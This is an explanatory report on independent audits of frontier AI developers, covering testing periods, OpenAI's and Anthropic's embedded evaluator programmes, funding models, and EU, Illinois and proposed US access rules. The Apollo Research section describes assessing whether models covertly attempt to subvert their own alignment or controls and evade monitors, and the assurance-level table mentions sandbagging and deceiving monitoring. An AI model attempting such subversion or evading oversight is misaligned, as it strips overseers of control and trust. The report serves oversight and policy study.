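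Developers' vetoes over publication distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose auditors examine ten safety claims, confirm six and refute four, and the developers block two of the refutations. Readers see six confirmations in eight reports, or 75%, although the auditors confirmed only 60% of the claims. Redactions can similarly distort a single report. Some are justified, since a report may contain task solutions or details of an unpatched weakness, but the auditor should be free to mark each gap and explain how it affects the conclusions.

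### How long evaluators get

Disclosed testing periods in 2025 and 2026 mostly ran from about a week to three weeks. miclchen collected these examples from developers' and evaluators' documents:

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
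| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

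The compilation omits tests of undisclosed length, so these cases may not be typical. Evaluators also can't always use the whole period. CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red teaming.

The clearest loss was Apollo Research's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in its system card, so readers at least know that the assessment is missing. If Apollo had run only the tests it could finish in time, readers might have mistaken a weak result for a reassuring one.

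Short tests tend to favour release because they give the evaluator fewer chances to find a problem. If an evaluator makes 50 independent attempts a day to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, it will have made 150 attempts after three days. By the 3/*n* rule, it can then say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 2%. After 20 days and 1,000 failed attempts, the limit falls to 0.3%. More computing power could speed up those attempts, but it would do little to speed up designing a new experiment or interpreting a strange transcript.

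Delaying every release by a month for testing would be expensive, but developers can avoid much of the delay by giving evaluators access earlier. OpenAI's red teamers began testing snapshots of GPT-4o in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its release, though individual testers may have had less time. An evaluator that starts this early can build its experiments on a checkpoint and use the last few days to repeat the most important ones on the final model.

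### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard on independence, access and transparency, describes at least 20 business days of testing as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. That matches the minimum in Charnock and colleagues' access levels. None of the testing periods in the table reached it. The closest was for GPT-5, where METR received the first checkpoint four weeks before release but spent three weeks on its evaluation.

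In the hypothetical audit, readers should be able to learn from the AEF-1 disclosures whether the developer paid (independence), whether the auditor had the right model and enough time (access), and whether the developer could alter the report (transparency). They can then give less weight to a three-day test that the developer paid for.

Disclosing that a test lasted three days doesn't give evaluators more time, and the word "often" lets developers argue that their new model is not novel enough. A shared standard could still strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations. If one small organisation insists on 20 days, a developer can hire a less demanding one, but this becomes harder if most credible evaluators also ask for 20 days.

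### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI tried out some of its terms from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

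The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November cover four organisations:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
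| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

According to OpenAI's task descriptions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, and records from the systems that monitor for misalignment. METR decides what to search for and which experiments to run, but OpenAI chose the training run. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

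Goodfire's work is closer to supplementation than to validation, because its main audience is the team whose models it studies. Mowshowitz likens it to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor has a conflict of interest if its client might buy it, and it should disclose that conflict in its reports.

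Apollo's task comes closest to an audit, since it will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion (undermining their own or their successors' alignment or controls).
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

A single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim, but confirming the claim would require records of all internal use and a reliable way to search them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. Even a thorough search would therefore support the claim only for those models and dates.

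Within these limits, Apollo gets relevant code and datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and rewards, and it can query checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material that it cannot technically provide, that would create a security risk or that it considers intellectual property, but it may not withhold something merely because it looks bad. That promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because Apollo cannot inspect the withheld material and an embarrassing record may also contain a trade secret.

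OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in knowing who discusses its secrets with outsiders. But an employee who wanted to report a missing test run would probably keep quiet because OpenAI would have to know first.

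Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI issues a company attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of the report. But in the invented case, an engineer might mention the run that scored 27. The assessor would then have to find that run in the logs or ask the developer to confirm it. If the developer declined, the assessor could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers would not learn the score. Asking the developer might also expose the engineer if only a few people knew about the run.

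OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer assess. It calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. They are a clear improvement on the summer's terms, under which readers could not tell whether something was missing. But if OpenAI removes the main evidence for a conclusion, readers still have to trust Apollo's judgement.

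### Altman's pledge and the critics

Critics compared the programme with the "employee-like access" Altman promised on 12 September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

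The lack of access to Slack is a serious gap, especially for Apollo's third claim. If a model did something odd during internal use, staff might mention it in a message long before anyone filed an incident report. A developer might not want outsiders reading every conversation about personnel or unreleased products, but it could let assessors search selected channels on its computers.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for timely safety claims. CNA reported that AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary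 information to rivals.

These are reasons for restricting access, but they don't make the access employee-like. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Transluce said its own pilot does not offer a comparable level of access. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step but said its terms did not meet Apollo's standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose its partners well, notes that the company presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. On the published terms, OpenAI has not yet kept that pledge, although the assessments may still find important problems.

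By early December Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what the agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. If Meinke is right, Apollo could learn something about training incentives but very little about internal use, which was one of its four questions.

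It is unclear from the public statements who is reading the agreement correctly. A contract could limit the harm from such disputes by listing the models, records and dates it covers, naming a neutral person to rule on disagreements within a few days, and extending the work by the length of any dispute. Without such terms, a developer can use up a four-month assessment by arguing about its terms. Apollo's right to describe the limits on its work in public gives it some leverage, and Meinke's complaint alerted readers to the problem months before a final report was due.

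### Anthropic's commitment

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. In September it announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values, CNBC (2026) reported. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

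Anthropic was also talking with METR and other non-profits about piloting "elements" of embedded evaluation, which the non-profits planned to fund with their own money. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November study, which shows that broad access does not guarantee an equally open report.

Anthropic has promised Accenture's staff access comparable to an employee's, which is more than OpenAI has provided. But Apollo's terms specify what happens when OpenAI withholds a record, redacts a passage or refuses to confirm an employee's statement. Accenture's evaluators will also need to know what happens in these cases, because an assessor with an employee's access could also have an employee's duty of confidentiality.

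### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, about a month before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A company spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

Korbak and Balesni said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Both had worked closely with outsiders. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also took part in the investigation and had been a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI.

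All three then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time and deny being the source of a leak to the press. They warn that remaining staff cannot know what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month becomes grounds for dismissal the next. Balesni separately wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

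The two accounts could describe the same conduct, since an employee may see a detailed message to an evaluator as ordinary cooperation while the company sees it as mishandling confidential information. The public evidence does not show what the three shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make interviews less informative. Employees who aren't sure what they may say will tend to say less, and may avoid the subjects an auditor most needs to hear about. A developer can reassure staff by giving them a written list of what they may tell auditors, and by promising not to punish anyone for a good-faith answer that goes slightly beyond it. The auditor should receive the same list, so that it can report which subjects staff could not discuss.

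### Who pays the auditor

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because, it says, the work is urgent. But an auditor who wants the next contract may avoid upsetting the client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research showing that such incentives systematically biased financial auditors' findings in management's favour. AI auditors usually produce technical findings rather than accounts, but they also have to judge which problems are serious enough to report.

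Conflicts of interest can come from an assessor's staff as well as its fees. Staff may own shares in an AI company where they used to work, or hope to work for the developer they are assessing. A large firm such as Accenture can probably survive losing one client more easily than a small evaluator could. But it still has a conflict if it also wants to sell the developer other services, as Arthur Andersen did with companies it audited.

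Philanthropy lets an evaluator work without charging a fee. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access to models and computing credits. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. In December 2024, however, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for recurring commitments of at least a million dollars, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising.

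An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access, a pressure that METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence also depends on what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report. Donors can also influence which questions an evaluator studies, because they may have their own views on which risks matter.

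Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. They compare these amounts to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Companies would have to change assessors after a set period, and assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

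If a pooled fund paid assessors, a developer could not punish a critical one by cancelling its fee. The developer could still refuse to let that assessor in, so the fund would need a rule that member developers must accept any qualified assessor it sends. Because the members share an interest in lenient audits, it is also important that the fund's board be independent. Rotating assessors takes time, since each new one has to learn how the company's systems work.

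Public money would remove the dependence on developers and donors. The British and American government institutes already test models on public budgets, and Anthropic thinks funding for independent evaluation should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". But a government can cut the budget of an institute whose findings it dislikes.

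Of these models, a pooled fund that assigns the assessors deals most directly with the conflict over renewal, but several rival companies would have to set it up together. Until then, a developer that pays its own auditor can reduce the pressure by paying a fixed fee in advance, committing to more than one assessment, and publishing the fee and any other business between the two.

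## What laws and official codes require developers to open

A developer that refuses an auditor's request can be fined if a law requires access, but usually loses little beyond goodwill if only a contract does. By December 2026, the European Commission had the legal power to demand access to a general-purpose AI model. Illinois's legal duty to hire an auditor, the first in the United States, was still more than a year away.

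| Regime | Who is checked, and by whom | What the developer must open | Who sees the result | Cost of refusing | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models, by the Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | Whatever the Commission's decision lists, up to source code and weights | The Commission, with no duty to publish | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026, case by case |
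| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, by qualified outside evaluators | Adequate access, information, time and resources | The AI Office, through the developer's report on the model | No fine of its own, but weaker evidence of obeying the AI Act | Published July 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, by a third party they hire | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | 1 January 2028, then yearly |
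| California | Developers assess themselves; two 2026 laws concern auditors | Safety frameworks and risk summaries | The public, with redactions | No required audit to refuse | Safety law in force; auditor laws signed in 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers assess themselves | Much the same as in California | The public, with redactions | No required audit to refuse | 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), yearly audit | Large developers, by a third party they hire | Materials, records, staff and systems | The public, with redactions; the Commerce Department in full | Up to $1 million a day | One year after enactment |
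| FRONTIER Act (bill), continuing assessment | Very large developers, by a licensed verifier | The same, unredacted | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time; the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million a day | One year after a licensed verifier is available |
| White House accord | Six companies, by an auditor or evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Whoever the contract allows | No legal penalty | Signed 29 September 2026 |

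### The European Commission's own evaluations

The AI Office is the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model to check whether the provider is obeying the AI Act if the provider's documents and answers are not enough. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission normally starts by asking for information, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. An evaluation is therefore closer to an investigation than to a yearly audit, and a model may never undergo one.

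Article 92 mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", so providers could argue that an API was enough. Less than two weeks before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission adopted more detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The rules allow the Commission to ask for the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its employees, which is more than OpenAI has offered its embedded assessors.

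The rules also address some practical obstacles that outside evaluators complain about. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so a provider cannot comply by offering an interface too slow to use. It can also make the provider stop logging the Commission's access where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require this. That would keep the Commission's searches and secret tasks out of the provider's logs.

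The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A ban would have excluded many of the most experienced evaluators, since evaluators have mostly gained their experience by working with developers. Providers can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

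Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds, and its experts must protect the provider's secrets. If the Commission confirmed that a model solves 20 of 100 hazardous cyber tasks, the public might never learn this. The finding could still lead to a fine for the provider. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

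### The European code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outsiders a more regular role. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, while others have to show this in some other way.

In the version published in July 2025, signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to doing their own testing. They also agree to provide adequate access, information, time and resources. The code's examples include a version of the model with few safeguards, past test results, computing power and engineering support. Its benchmark for most evaluations is 20 business days, the same as in AEF-1.

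A signatory can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The signatory makes that comparison first, so there may be no outsider to check whether the two models really are similar. The second is when it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

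The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce. But a developer might also fail to find an evaluator because it offers poor terms, and the AI Office would have to look at the offer to tell which was the cause.

### Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed it in July 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

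From 2028, each of these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these and related duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it.

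The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may forbid notes or copies.

How much the Act requires a developer to open depends on the developer's own framework, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to apply stronger safeguards to any model that solves 25 of the 100 cyber tasks. The auditor needs the results of every run to check that promise, so it has a good claim to see the run that scored 27. If the auditor asks to fine-tune the model to find out whether the score could go higher, the developer can answer that it never promised such a test. The auditor's claim to query the model or interview engineers is weaker still, because the Act mentions materials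 but not systems or staff.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. These officials can request access to the report, but the Act makes this access subject to redactions too. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them. No official has an explicit right to check the redacted text, although the Act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes hold one.

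A developer that does not get the required audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The Act sets no separate penalty for withholding a record from an auditor, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the record was not the audit the Act requires.

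The Act protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but only if they report it to state or federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. This does not include the auditor, so an engineer who told the auditor about the missing run could not rely on this protection. The dismissals at OpenAI show why that matters to staff.

### California, New York and the White House accord

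California and New York have safety laws similar in structure to Illinois's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both require developers to assess their risks and publish information about them. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no duty comparable to the Illinois audit requirement in either law.

California has started with auditors rather than developers. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which establishes standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes the two laws as covering who may do audits and how well they must do them. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the most powerful developers should have to host embedded evaluators, and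 whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

Illinois could benefit from such a definition. Its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The phrase comes from accounting, where professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards. AI auditing has few of them yet, so an Illinois auditor has little to cite when a developer refuses a request.

The White House accord adds no legal pressure, because it is voluntary.

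### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of check. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but auditors would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. A company that has trained a frontier model would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

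Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough, so it would have to consider whether 25 was a sensible threshold. The bill defines an acceptable level of mitigation as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to judge from test scores, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

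Several provisions would close gaps that exist in contracts and in the Illinois law:

- The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same moment, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften it first.
- The report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access.
- If officials thought a redaction in the public version was too broad, the department could read the full report and rule on it.
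- If new information made an earlier favourable finding invalid, the verifier would have seven days to say so.
- The department could order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding.

Refusing access would cost a very large developer up to $1 million a day. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. This immunity could persuade small organisations to take on work that might otherwise bankrupt them. It would also remove one of an auditor's usual reasons to be careful, leaving the threat of losing its licence to deter carelessness.

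Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that has not become law. The original text would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that included third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan released an outline on 19 November under which stricter state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and the new version would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

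The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its supporters will probably have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If a federal audit law passes, Illinois can let developers comply with that law instead of its own, provided the federal requirements are at least roughly as strict.

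### Why "appropriate" access is hard to enforce

All these texts describe access by its purpose. It must be "appropriate" to the evaluation, "reasonably necessary" for the audit, or adequate for the evaluator's work. Suppose an auditor wants to fine-tune the model that scored 20, and the developer offers an API to the public version. The developer can say that an API is appropriate for measuring what customers can do, and the auditor can answer that it is inappropriate for measuring what a determined attacker could do. Both would be right, and a judge would have to decide which measurement the law requires without a technical definition to apply.

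The same words cause less trouble in the EU because the Commission both requests the access and defines it. Its decision has to list the technical means, the components and the deadline, so the request is specific before a provider can refuse it. An auditor in Illinois has no such power. It has to persuade the client that pays it, and the Act provides no quick way to settle a disagreement. In practice, the auditor may accept the narrower reading and describe the limits in its report.

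The EU already regulates auditors' access to large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. If a platform removes confidential passages from the public report, it must send the European Commission the complete report and its reasons for the removals.

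Those terms give auditors stronger access rights than the ones in Illinois. Their weakness is the standard auditors have to measure against. The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and the detailed audit rules require each platform to tell its auditor which benchmarks it used to judge its own compliance. An auditor can depart from those benchmarks, but has to defend that choice without an agreed technical standard. For AI, a right to full access probably won't produce comparable audits unless someone other than the company also defines what counts as passing.

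There is a good case for flexible wording. The best way to uncover a hidden ability has changed several times in a few years, so a law that named today's methods could soon require developers to open things nobody needs while leaving out something important. A fixed list would also make some developers expose their weights for claims that auditors could check through an API. Developers can also come to treat a list as the most they have to provide. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law.

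Flexible wording also lets developers provide only minimal access, because they can choose the least demanding reading of "appropriate." It makes audits hard to compare, too. Two developers could each report that an auditor with appropriate access found no serious problem, even if one auditor had fine-tuned the model and the other had only chatted with it.

Legislators could keep the general word in the law and put a default level of access in rules that a regulator can update every year. The access levels AL1 to AL3 could serve as a first draft. A developer could offer less than the default but would have to give the regulator its reasons, and the auditor would have to publish the level it received.

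Another option is to define outside auditors' access by what a company's own safety staff have. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees. This standard keeps up with the technology because auditors would get any new tool the company gives its safety team. It works badly if the company keeps that team away from the relevant systems, so it also needs a fixed minimum level of access. The combination seems better than either general wording alone or a detailed list in the law itself.

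### Testers without a contract

Academics, journalists and hobbyists can run many useful tests for weaknesses in a public model with an ordinary account. But AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or request certain harmful content. Someone who tests whether a filter works may therefore break these terms, and can lose the account partway through the study.

A company often can't tell a tester from an attacker, so suspending a tester isn't necessarily an attempt to suppress criticism. But it has much the same effect if testers avoid the subjects most likely to get them banned. In the United States, some testers also worry about being sued or prosecuted under anti-hacking laws. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and because it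 was written with software flaws in mind, it is less clear how far it covers someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies offer two kinds of safe harbour. The legal one would be a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow set rules for disclosing their findings. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. The technical one matters more for everyday work, because companies can close an account in seconds and rarely need to go to court.

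The European code of practice contains a limited version of the legal promise. Signatories that give independent evaluators access after a release agree not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The promise does not clearly cover someone who simply opens an account and starts testing.

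Companies can fairly object that attackers would also call themselves researchers. Conditions like those in the code would address most of this concern, because anyone who published a working recipe for a weapon would break them and lose the protection. Requiring researchers to register in advance would help with the remaining cases, provided that the company being tested does not control the register. California's new registry of evaluators might one day be used for this, though it would probably not include a student with a good idea and an ordinary account.

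## How much access each level of assurance needs

A law that requires "appropriate" access doesn't specify how much an auditor needs to see before others can rely on its verdict. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels. The levels apply to unfavourable conclusions as well as favourable ones, so an audit at a high level could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

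### The four levels

Each level includes the access of the one before it.

| Level and length | Added access | Methods | Example conclusion | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | API to several model versions, reasoning text, token probabilities, filters on or off, some internal documents, company attestations about training | The auditor's own tests, limited red teaming, interviews about governance | Three weeks of API testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
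| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Grey-box access, removal of all safeguards, safety cases, samples of logs and training data, records of compute, decisions and incidents, staff from several departments | Repeating some internal tests, extensive red teaming, checks for sandbagging, comparing audited and deployed models | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs |
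| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal safety messages, authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Compute accounts show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, hardware attestation, dismantling sample chips, whistleblower bounties | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in established cryptography |

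If an AAL-1 auditor examined the developer that published only the lowest of its three cyber scores, it would run its own tests and might never learn of the other runs. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 auditor to catch this kind of cherry-picking, but the auditor could still miss it if staff had deleted the records. An AAL-3 auditor would have been monitoring during the runs, so the developer would also have to deceive the monitoring system. AAL-4 is meant for cases where that kind of deception is a real worry, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

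These assurance levels don't match the access levels AL1 to AL3. For example, AAL-1 includes token probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL2. They also put a helpful-only model in AL1, while Brundage and colleagues list the removal of all safeguards only at AAL-2 and above. A contract should therefore list the specific access the auditor will get, as well as the level.

### From the developer's statements to direct evidence

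The most important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor takes the developer's formal statements largely at face value, and some other industries would not call such work an audit. An AAL-2 auditor uses the developer's documents to decide where to look, but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself.

During METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a statement about its training, but METR still depended on Anthropic to investigate. An AAL-2 auditor would have examined a sample of the training records.

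At AAL-2, the auditor still has to trust that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the areas it samples are representative. The sample can be unrepresentative even when the company isn't deceiving the auditor, as OpenAI's incomplete first set of transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### Costs and readiness dates

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, they suggest counting a company as leading if, within the past year, it produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

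| Level | Estimated cost | Readiness, as predicted in January 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now | In use |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Partly reached |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Very unlikely by then |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | No sign that it is close |

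The AAL-2 figure looks low. On a budget of $1 million, a six-person team working for four months, like Apollo Research's at OpenAI, would have about $42,000 per person per month for salaries, overheads and computing. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access in the Hugging Face investigation alone, and paying a similar amount would leave $25,000 per person per month. The estimate is more realistic if the developer provides the computing for free.

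Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. In their reports on the proposal, Fortune (2026) and The Decoder both likened it to the outside testing already taking place, which made it sound more common than it was.

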